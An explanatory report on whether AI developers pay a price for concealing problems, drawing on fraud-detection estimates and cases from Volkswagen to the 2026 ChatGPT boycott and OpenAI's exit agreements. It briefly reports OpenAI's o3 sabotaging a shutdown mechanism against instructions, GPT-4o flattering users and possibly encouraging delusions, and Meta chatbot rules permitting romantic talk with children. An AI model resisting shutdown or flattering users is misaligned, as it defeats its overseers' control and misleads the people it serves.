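*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of America's five largest accounting firms, to estimate how many corporate frauds go undiscovered. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for similar fraud.

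If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and if this scrutiny exposed all of their existing frauds, then

detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of Andersen's clients exposed

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one in three. Dyck and colleagues estimated the actual rate at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Their estimate varied with the definition of misconduct, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases that led to one type of enforcement release.

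The first assumption looks reasonable. Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct before the collapse. The second is almost certainly false, because some frauds must have gone undetected even under this scrutiny. Other companies probably also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron. Both errors make detection look more likely than it is, so Dyck and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit.

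The condition for disclosure was p(D + C) > D + B, where B is what the company gains by continuing the practice in secret. With D = 10, as in the earlier examples, the cover-up penalty C must exceed:

| Detection probability p | If B = 0 | If B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 32 | 53 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.45 | 12 | 23 |

At the central estimate, a company has a financial reason to confess only if it expects a cover-up penalty at least twice as large as the cost of confessing, even if the hidden practice earns it nothing. The accounting cases do not suggest such a penalty. If a company's shares fall by about 25% whether it confesses or someone else exposes it, confessing costs 25% for certain, while staying silent with a one in three chance of exposure costs much less, about 8% on average.

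To see whether the fraud was worth starting, suppose a company inflates its value by a dollar and keeps the dollar if nobody finds out. If exposed, it loses that dollar and another $3.08, Karpoff and colleagues estimate. If the probability of exposure (p) is 0.33, the company loses about 35 cents on average, which makes fraud a slightly losing investment. But 0.33 is an upper limit, and the company breaks even at p = 0.245, so the true odds may have favoured the fraud.

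Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. One reason may be that a manager who owns little of the company's stock can gain a bonus or keep a job through a fraud that costs the shareholders far more. An AI executive who hides a failed test to protect a launch date may likewise benefit personally while shareholders bear most of the loss.

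The estimate of one in three is probably too high for unsafe practices at AI companies, because far fewer professional investigators examine a developer's internal tests than a public company's accounts. Public companies have to publish audited accounts, and American lawyers look for misstatements whenever a large company's share price drops sharply. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls, also have a reason to search. However, the estimate, which is for securities fraud, already includes some cases that had nothing to do with accounts. For example, shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on illegal price fixing.

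### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel scandal harmed strangers as well as deceiving customers. From about 2009, the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

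Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, roughly €25 billion, in the first two trading days after the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the company's emissions violation. Fines, compensation and repairs eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Since that exceeds the fall in market value, this crude comparison leaves no loss to attribute to reputational damage. A proper estimate might find some, because investors could not have known the final bill and the shares fell further in the following weeks.

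The Volkswagen group sold about 9.9 million vehicles in 2015, some 2% fewer than the year before. In 2016 it sold 10.3 million and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Buyers in much of the world either didn't mind the misconduct or didn't mind it enough to stop buying the cars. Most of the money the company lost went to regulators, courts and the owners of affected vehicles.

The scandal also hurt other German carmakers. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 105,000 sales in the United States as a result, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers turned away from diesel, and some switched from Volkswagen to other German cars, but the largest effect was a loss of faith in German engineering. This is the shared blame that Tirole's theory describes. It also suggests that an AI developer can't count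 on winning the customers a rival loses in a scandal.

Volkswagen used software to cheat every official emissions test for years, but a small university team got around it by testing the cars on the road. The team could do this because anyone can hire a car and measure its exhaust emissions. Outsiders can test AI models that are on sale in much the same way, but not unreleased ones.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

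In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The company had known about the transfer since 2015 and had asked for the data to be deleted, but it had not told the affected users, which counts as concealment under this report's definition.

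A #DeleteFacebook campaign spread widely. Facebook's shares fell by about 7% on the first day of trading after the news and by about 18% within ten days, but they recovered the whole loss by mid-May. In June, 1.47 billion people used Facebook each day, 11% more than a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue rose 42%.

Users' own reports suggest a much larger exodus. In a Pew survey later that year, about a quarter of American users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the previous twelve months, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. Many of them must have come back or kept using the website. The number of daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at 185 million through the spring, so the scandal may have slowed growth there without reversing it. Worldwide growth can also hide departures, because new users in Asia offset losses in the United States.

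Facebook's users could not easily punish it by leaving, because their friends were on Facebook. They also paid nothing. Facebook's revenue came from advertisers, who had not been harmed by the data transfer and had good reason to stay as long as the users did. An AI subscriber can switch to a rival chatbot more easily, and the developer loses her subscription fee when she does. But most chatbot users also pay nothing, so the developer loses little income when they leave.

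In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' privacy. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, obtained a further $100 million because Facebook had described misuse of data as a hypothetical risk when it knew the misuse had already happened. The second penalty is about as close as any case comes to an explicit price for a misleading statement. It equaled about half a day of Facebook's revenue, which was $70.7 billion that year.

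### Restaurant hygiene grades

Customers can respond strongly when information reaches them in a usable form. Los Angeles County inspectors had been visiting restaurant kitchens for years, but few diners saw their reports. In 1998, the county began turning inspection results into letter grades, which most restaurants had to display at the entrance.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' hygiene scores rose after they began posting their grades, and that diners began to consider hygiene. A restaurant with an A earned about 5.7% more than it otherwise would have, while one with a C earned about 1% less. These effects are modest, but restaurants have thin margins and cleaning a kitchen is usually cheap.

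Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but that finding has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Admissions then fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. There is therefore better evidence that grades changed where people ate than that they kept people healthy.

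Diners could easily act on the grades because they saw them when choosing where to eat, could compare them at a glance and often had another restaurant nearby. They were also the ones who would get sick. Most importantly, a public inspector had checked the kitchen, so a restaurant could not improve its grade by omitting problems from a report. An AI developer, however, writes its own system card and decides which results to include.

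### From listed companies to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, without traded shares, so event studies can't show what their scandals cost. Investors value the two companies only every few months, when they raise money, and by then news about revenue and new models also affects the valuation. Google and Meta have traded shares, but their advertising businesses are so large that the effect of a single AI incident could be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

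Investors in a private company can demand information that the public never sees, and they have good reason to punish a founder who lies to them. The results on false accounts suggest how severe that punishment could be. Karpoff and colleagues found that reputational penalties made up a larger share of the total loss at companies that spent money on research and development, owned few physical assets for their size or carried heavy debts. Such companies depend on promises that outsiders can't easily enforce. AI developers also depend on research and other people's money, though they spend unusually large amounts on buildings and chips. But an investor who learns privately of a safety problem may prefer to keep it secret, because publicity would reduce the value of the investment.

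If an AI developer were listed on a stock market, its shareholders could sue it for hiding an incident that mattered to the share price, even if the direct victims had no ties to the company. The threat of a lawsuit would discourage concealment only when the incident was large enough to interest investors. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably was not large enough, because OpenAI's paying customers lost nothing from it. Research on polluters suggests that the penalty in such a case would be close to whatever the law imposes, or close to zero if the law imposes nothing.

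## The 2026 departures from ChatGPT and what users reacted to

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares that could fall when it angers the public, but it can lose customers. Research firms can estimate how many leave by tracking apps, websites and card payments. The reaction they measured in early 2026 was unusually strong. Activists were already urging people to cancel ChatGPT when OpenAI agreed on 27 February to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work.

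### The QuitGPT campaign

Dozens of left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Their main complaint was that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. They also objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. Neither complaint concerned what OpenAI knew about the risks of its models. The marketing professor Scott Galloway had inspired the group by arguing that a drop in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could affect the wider stock market and put pressure on Trump.

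Some people who left had more than one reason. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and its rambling replies when he heard about the donation and cancelled. Asked in a survey what the company could have done to keep him, he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." Hirschman thought a firm learns little from customers who leave quietly, but a cancellation survey lets them complain as they leave. Still, OpenAI would have learned from Stephen's answer that he objected to the donation, but not that he was also unhappy with the coding.

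The campaign's own totals grew quickly. In mid-February it claimed 17,000 sign-ups, which TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called difficult to verify. It then claimed 700,000 pledges, which Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* also treated as unverified. Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews that the claim was 1.5 million people by 2 March. It reached 2.5 million within days. In June, the campaign claimed four million "actions", according to Caswell (2026) in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

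These totals don't all count the same thing. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the 2.5 million included anyone who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Someone who had never paid OpenAI could therefore be counted for reposting a message. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

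### The Pentagon deal

According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in February to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models or lose its federal contracts and be labelled a "supply chain risk". That label would stop other government contractors from working with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Claude, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

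OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said that the company had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and would run the models only in the cloud, with safeguards it controlled. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and its limit on monitoring Americans covered only their "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this did not rule out the use of location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers.

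Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions on X and asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract language under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the change. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

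Public pressure changed the contract, or at least its published wording, within three days. Critics could press for the change because they had the text and could point to the phrase they disliked. They can't check whether the military keeps to the new wording, because the work is classified and OpenAI runs the software that is supposed to detect violations. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new language also leave room for argument about surveillance that is a by-product of something else. A company in OpenAI's position might conclude that it should negotiate better terms next time, or publish less of the contract.

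### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The most quoted number from that weekend comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, compared with a usual day-to-day change of 9%. Almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. Lee gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 10,000 to 39,500 or from 100,000 to 395,000.

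An average daily rise of 9% is also possible with little or no growth over the month. If uninstalls alternated between 100 and 150 a day, they would rise by 50% one day and fall by 33% the next, and the average daily change would be a rise of about 8%.

Lee's comparison with the previous 30 days is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their usual level. Sensor Tower's later account, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), puts the peak in the week of 9 to 15 March, again at about three times the average. If uninstalls had stayed that high on all 16 days from the deal to the end of that week, the extra departures would have equalled about a month of ordinary ones. A company would notice that loss, but people who delete an app may still use the website, keep paying or come back.

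ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Part of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull, since Lee also found that daily users were only 2% below the previous week. Complaints rose more steeply than departures. One-star reviews grew by 775% on the Saturday, and the app received more than 5,000 on Monday 2 March. According to AIChief, 250.5 million people worldwide used the app that Monday.

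Claude's gains were more visible than ChatGPT's losses. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% the next day, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time. In Huang's figures, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT has led every day since, but by a much smaller margin than before.

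Claude also started from a small base, so large percentages could mean few people. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. On 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%, so ChatGPT added about 18 times as many people that day as Claude did. Most of them were probably returning after the weekend.

### From March to September

ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott, but its share of people using AI assistants fell. Its app reached one billion monthly users in May, faster than any app before it, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). ChatGPT's share of users had dropped below half for the first time in March. By the end of May it was 46.4%, compared with 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

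The latest figures look far better for OpenAI. The marketing agency Graphite, using data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, found that ChatGPT received 81.4% of visits to the largest assistants from July to September, while no rival reached 10%. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that visits to ChatGPT hit a record 61.35 billion in September, up almost 20% after seven months of hardly any growth. But Similarweb's own count of website visits, in *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), shows ChatGPT's share falling from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026.

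| What the firm counted | Period | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| People using each assistant's app or website | End of May 2026 | 46.4% |
| Visits to websites only | May 2026 | About 53% |
| Visits to websites and apps | July to September 2026 | 81.4% |

The three shares can all be right. Sensor Tower counts a person who opens Gemini once a month the same as one who opens ChatGPT ten times a day, whereas Graphite counts every visit. According to Sensor Tower's other figures, ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users at the end of May, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, so ChatGPT had 55% of the users of these three. But its users spent about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 100 minutes for Gemini and 120 for Claude. If those averages hold for all users, ChatGPT had about 71% of the time.

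Counting only website visits misses even more, because most use of AI assistants takes place in mobile apps, according to Search Engine Land's report on an earlier Graphite study. A user who moves from the website to the app looks like a lost customer in web data. App use could also explain why, as the research institute Epoch AI noticed, ChatGPT's web traffic grew only about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025 while its weekly users roughly tripled.

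A worldwide total can also hide an American boycott, because Americans account for only 8.8% of the traffic in Graphite's data. If a tenth of that American traffic had disappeared, the world total would have fallen by less than 1%, and growth in India or Brazil could easily have offset the loss, just as users elsewhere masked departures from Facebook in 2018. Huang found that Claude's share of users in the United States rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later.

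These estimates are imprecise. Similarweb estimated that generative AI websites received an average of 9.5 billion visits a month in the year to May, while Sensor Tower counted more than 67 billion in the first quarter, or about 22 billion a month. The firms may include different sites. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* reported estimates of 18 to 30 million total consumer users for Claude in March, but Sensor Tower counted 245 million monthly users two months later. A change of a few points in Claude's share means little when the firms disagree this widely about its size.

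Technical faults can also look like users leaving. In October 2026, the number of visitors many websites recorded from ChatGPT fell by nearly half within days. Search Engine Journal traced much of the apparent drop to links that had lost the tag identifying ChatGPT as their source.

### Other reasons to switch

ChatGPT was losing ground before the Pentagon deal. On 5 February, Fortune (2026) cited data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that Gemini's share of the chatbot app market had risen from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reported that Gemini's website visits doubled between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's rose by about 1%, and that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose after Google released Gemini 3. Gemini also had a large distribution advantage because Google builds it into Android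 phones. Google took no part in the Pentagon dispute and was not being praised for its principles, yet its gains explain a good deal of the fall in ChatGPT's share to below half.

Claude's rise also began early. It ranked 124th in Apple's American store on 28 January and had climbed about a hundred places before the last week of February. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The Free Press Journal names these commercials as one cause of a rise in paying customers that was especially steep between January and February. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but both figures count from the start of the year.

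Claude's growth continued after news coverage faded. Card payments by about 28 million American consumers suggest that the number of people paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). In the first quarter, Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on US advertising as it had a year earlier, and OpenAI spent about nine times as much. Anthropic also added a feature to Claude that imports a user's history from a rival chatbot, which makes switching easier whatever the user's reason.

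YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* has the best data on individual customers, whom it tracked through Americans' emailed receipts. Of the 40,857 people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. Of the 2,439 who paid for both, 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT. A quarter of them kept only Claude, and 5% kept only ChatGPT.

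These figures fit the idea that leaving is easiest for people who already have an alternative. They don't show that the Pentagon deal drove anyone away. YipitData gives no retention rate for an earlier half-year, so nobody can tell how many of the 20% who left would have gone anyway. It may also have missed some cancellations. People who paid for two chatbots in December were probably comparing them closely, and may have preferred Claude for their work.

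No published study appears to have followed people as they switched from ChatGPT and asked them why. Two papers from 2026 examine users' preferences more generally. *Beyond Benchmarks* surveyed people about their choice of assistant, and ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important than better answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* analysed Reddit posts around new releases. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which opinion worsened, and a major complaint was a new weekly usage limit that cut people off in the middle of a task.

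### A public decision and hidden risks

The boycott is a poor test of whether users punish concealment, because OpenAI announced the Pentagon deal itself and published the disputed clauses a day later. The episode therefore gives a rough idea of the disclosure penalty, D, but not of the cover-up penalty, C, or the detection probability, p.

The departures count against the view that customers care only about harm to themselves. Most people who deleted ChatGPT had no reason to fear an autonomous weapon, although some Americans may have feared surveillance. But OpenAI's decision was unusually easy to judge. Users knew who had made it and when, and a rival with a similar product had just given up a government contract rather than agree to the military's terms. Users could take a side in five minutes by swapping one free app for another.

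*Pathways to AGI* suggests that Claude's surge may show a closer match between Anthropic's mission and its market than critics had assumed. Anthropic's other decision that week makes this hard to accept fully. On 24 February, it put into effect a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

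That change bears more directly on catastrophic risk than the wording of one military contract, yet Anthropic still gained users. Many new customers had probably never heard of the policy. Others may have known about it and still thought Anthropic the more careful company, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the change. Anthropic did not conceal the change, so this was not a test of concealment either. It does suggest that a developer can publicly weaken a safety commitment with little commercial harm when a more dramatic story is in the news.

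The agent incidents of the summer came closer to the kind of conduct a developer might hide, but they caused no visible drop in ChatGPT's traffic. September, when the Medicare breach became public, was its busiest month on record. Students returning from holidays may account for some of the visits, and worried American customers could have left without the worldwide total falling. Users angry about the incidents also had no obvious alternative, since no leading rival had made a point of refusing to build such agents. The victims were mostly strangers to these users, and ChatGPT's features all still worked.

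Users have forced OpenAI to act quickly when they disliked a change to ChatGPT. In the spring of 2025, many complained that an update had made it too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. That August, pressure from users worked against caution. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it described as better at programming and less likely to invent facts, but many users found it colder than GPT-4o, which they had grown attached to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman responded to their complaints by bringing GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October he promised a version with more of the personality they had liked.

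OpenAI had already had to tone down GPT-4o's flattery in the spring. The model's admirers could notice a loss of warmth in a single conversation, but they could not as easily notice whether it was encouraging someone else's delusions. The threat of losing paying customers therefore pushed OpenAI towards behaviour that users could notice themselves. The reprieve was temporary, and by February 2026 OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* clarified that the new boycott was not about the model's retirement.

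## AI company practices exposed by staff, journalists and outside reviewers

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal itself, but since 2024 employees, journalists and outside researchers have exposed practices that AI companies had kept quiet. OpenAI abandoned one of these practices within six days of its exposure, but another revelation about the company led to no visible change.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

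From 2019, OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing employees included a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. She reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, which made the terms less likely to become public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, could speak about the agreement because he had refused to sign it, at the risk of losing most of his family's wealth.

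Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents that made his reply harder to believe. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) recounts that Altman had signed papers in April 2023 giving OpenAI wide powers to take back former employees' equity. OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements and had resisted when at least two asked for longer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

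Altman's signature on the company papers doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause. Some former staff thought he had misled them more generally. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov was working for Anthropic, a rival, at the time.

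Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that executives faced questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard paperwork and released most people who had made it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release did not cover anyone whose agreement also bound OpenAI not to criticise them. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported.

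Six days of publicity were enough to make OpenAI remove a clause it had already known about for a month. Removing it was a small concession. If OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, it was giving up only a threat. The people complaining included its own staff, who had a personal stake in the contract and rival employers who wanted to hire them, so they had more influence over OpenAI than most customers have over a developer.

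In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requesting the new text if it had. OpenAI had announced changes ten weeks earlier, but Grassley still had to request the contracts to find out what they now said. Warren and Trahan (2024) also cited the exit agreements in a letter to Altman. No fine appears to have followed, so the measurable consequences were several apologies and months of attention from Congress.

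### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people who spoke anonymously. The Star carried the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

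OpenAI's executives did not make the breach public because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the decision harmed nobody outside the company. It still counts as concealment, since OpenAI withheld a known security failure, and outsiders who didn't know about the hacker could not check what the executives believed about him.

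After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information and that the decision was political. OpenAI said his security concerns played no part in the decision and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

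There is little evidence that the exposure harmed OpenAI. The company had set up a safety and security committee, with a former head of the National Security Agency as a member, before the story appeared, so the story did not prompt that step. The cover-up penalty, C, seems to have been close to zero. By July 2024 the intrusion was old, no customer had lost anything, and annoyed readers had nothing specific to demand.

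The story took 15 months to come out, even though everyone at OpenAI, then several hundred people, had heard about it in April 2023. The exit agreement may help explain the delay. Anyone who left during most of that time faced it, and the story appeared six weeks after OpenAI released its former employees from it. The timing could be a coincidence, since the two sources may have been current employees, whose duty of confidentiality had not changed.

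### Warnings without new facts

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half of the signatories withheld their names.

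OpenAI had met much of the first demand twelve days earlier. In reply to the rest, it told Android Authority (2024) that rigorous debate was crucial and that employees could already use an anonymous hotline or go to its safety committee. Both were internal to the company, but the signatories had asked for a route outside it. OpenAI did not accept the demand about confidential information, which would have been a much bigger concession because it would have given employees some say over which secrets the company could keep.

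Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling the company reckless while offering few details. That description is fair, but the signatories were complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. Without a document or an incident, journalists could report only that some well-informed people were worried. OpenAI later adopted a new whistleblower policy, following similar steps by Anthropic, although both companies had lobbied against laws that protect whistleblowers, according to The Information.

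David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks.

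Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this makes occasional failures almost certain, and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power and aviation, which build in several layers of protection because people and equipment will fail. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

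The essay is strong evidence that a senior insider thought the company was careless, but it did not expose a hidden practice. The Israeli business paper Globes, in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, notes that OpenAI had itself reported the two incidents Robinson used as examples. He may have known of nothing worse, or he may have known things he wasn't free to publish. OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

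In Hirschman's terms, Robinson used exit to gain a louder voice. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. With him gone, OpenAI will publish its next system card without his involvement, and it may replace him with someone less inclined to object.

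### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules for what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had deleted the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them and before the article came out. A spokesman said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That description is odd given how many departments had approved the text, though people who approve a long document don't always read all of it. Meta declined to release the revised version, so the public could not check the correction.

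Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies before the end of the month. About two weeks after the article, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or hold romantic conversations with teenagers, and that it would limit which chatbot characters teenagers could use. It said these measures were temporary while it worked on permanent ones.

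Meta lost little money, and its revenue from July to September was 26% higher than a year before. As in the Cambridge Analytica affair, advertisers had no strong reason to leave. Most of the pressure came from politicians, who could apply it because the document contained sentences that nobody would defend in public. Parents could not have discovered the rules by trying the chatbot, since one bad conversation might have been a malfunction, but the document showed that Meta had permitted such conversations.

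### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can at least see when a developer hasn't published a system card. In 2025, three leading developers released models without one, and researchers noticed each time.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, arguing that the version was experimental and didn't need one yet. About three weeks later it published a short card, which one expert on AI governance called "meager" and "worrisome" (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*). In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety-reporting pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

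OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it needed no system card because it was not a "frontier" model. The company has never published one. In May it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that explains how it tests its models. Within days Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade could run that test because o3 was already on sale.

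xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July with no card at all. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, which was awkward for the OpenAI ones, given GPT-4.1. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results until 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

That same week, on 8 July, the Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X, where millions of people could read them. xAI reacted to this visible fault within hours by deleting posts and restricting the chatbot, and it apologised four days later. It took weeks to react to the missing report. The delay did not deter the Pentagon, which announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July.

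Companies published model cards more promptly for later releases. OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 that November, all had one on launch day, though a card published on time can still leave out a great deal. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, but European rules that took effect in August 2025 also gave the companies a legal reason to document their models.

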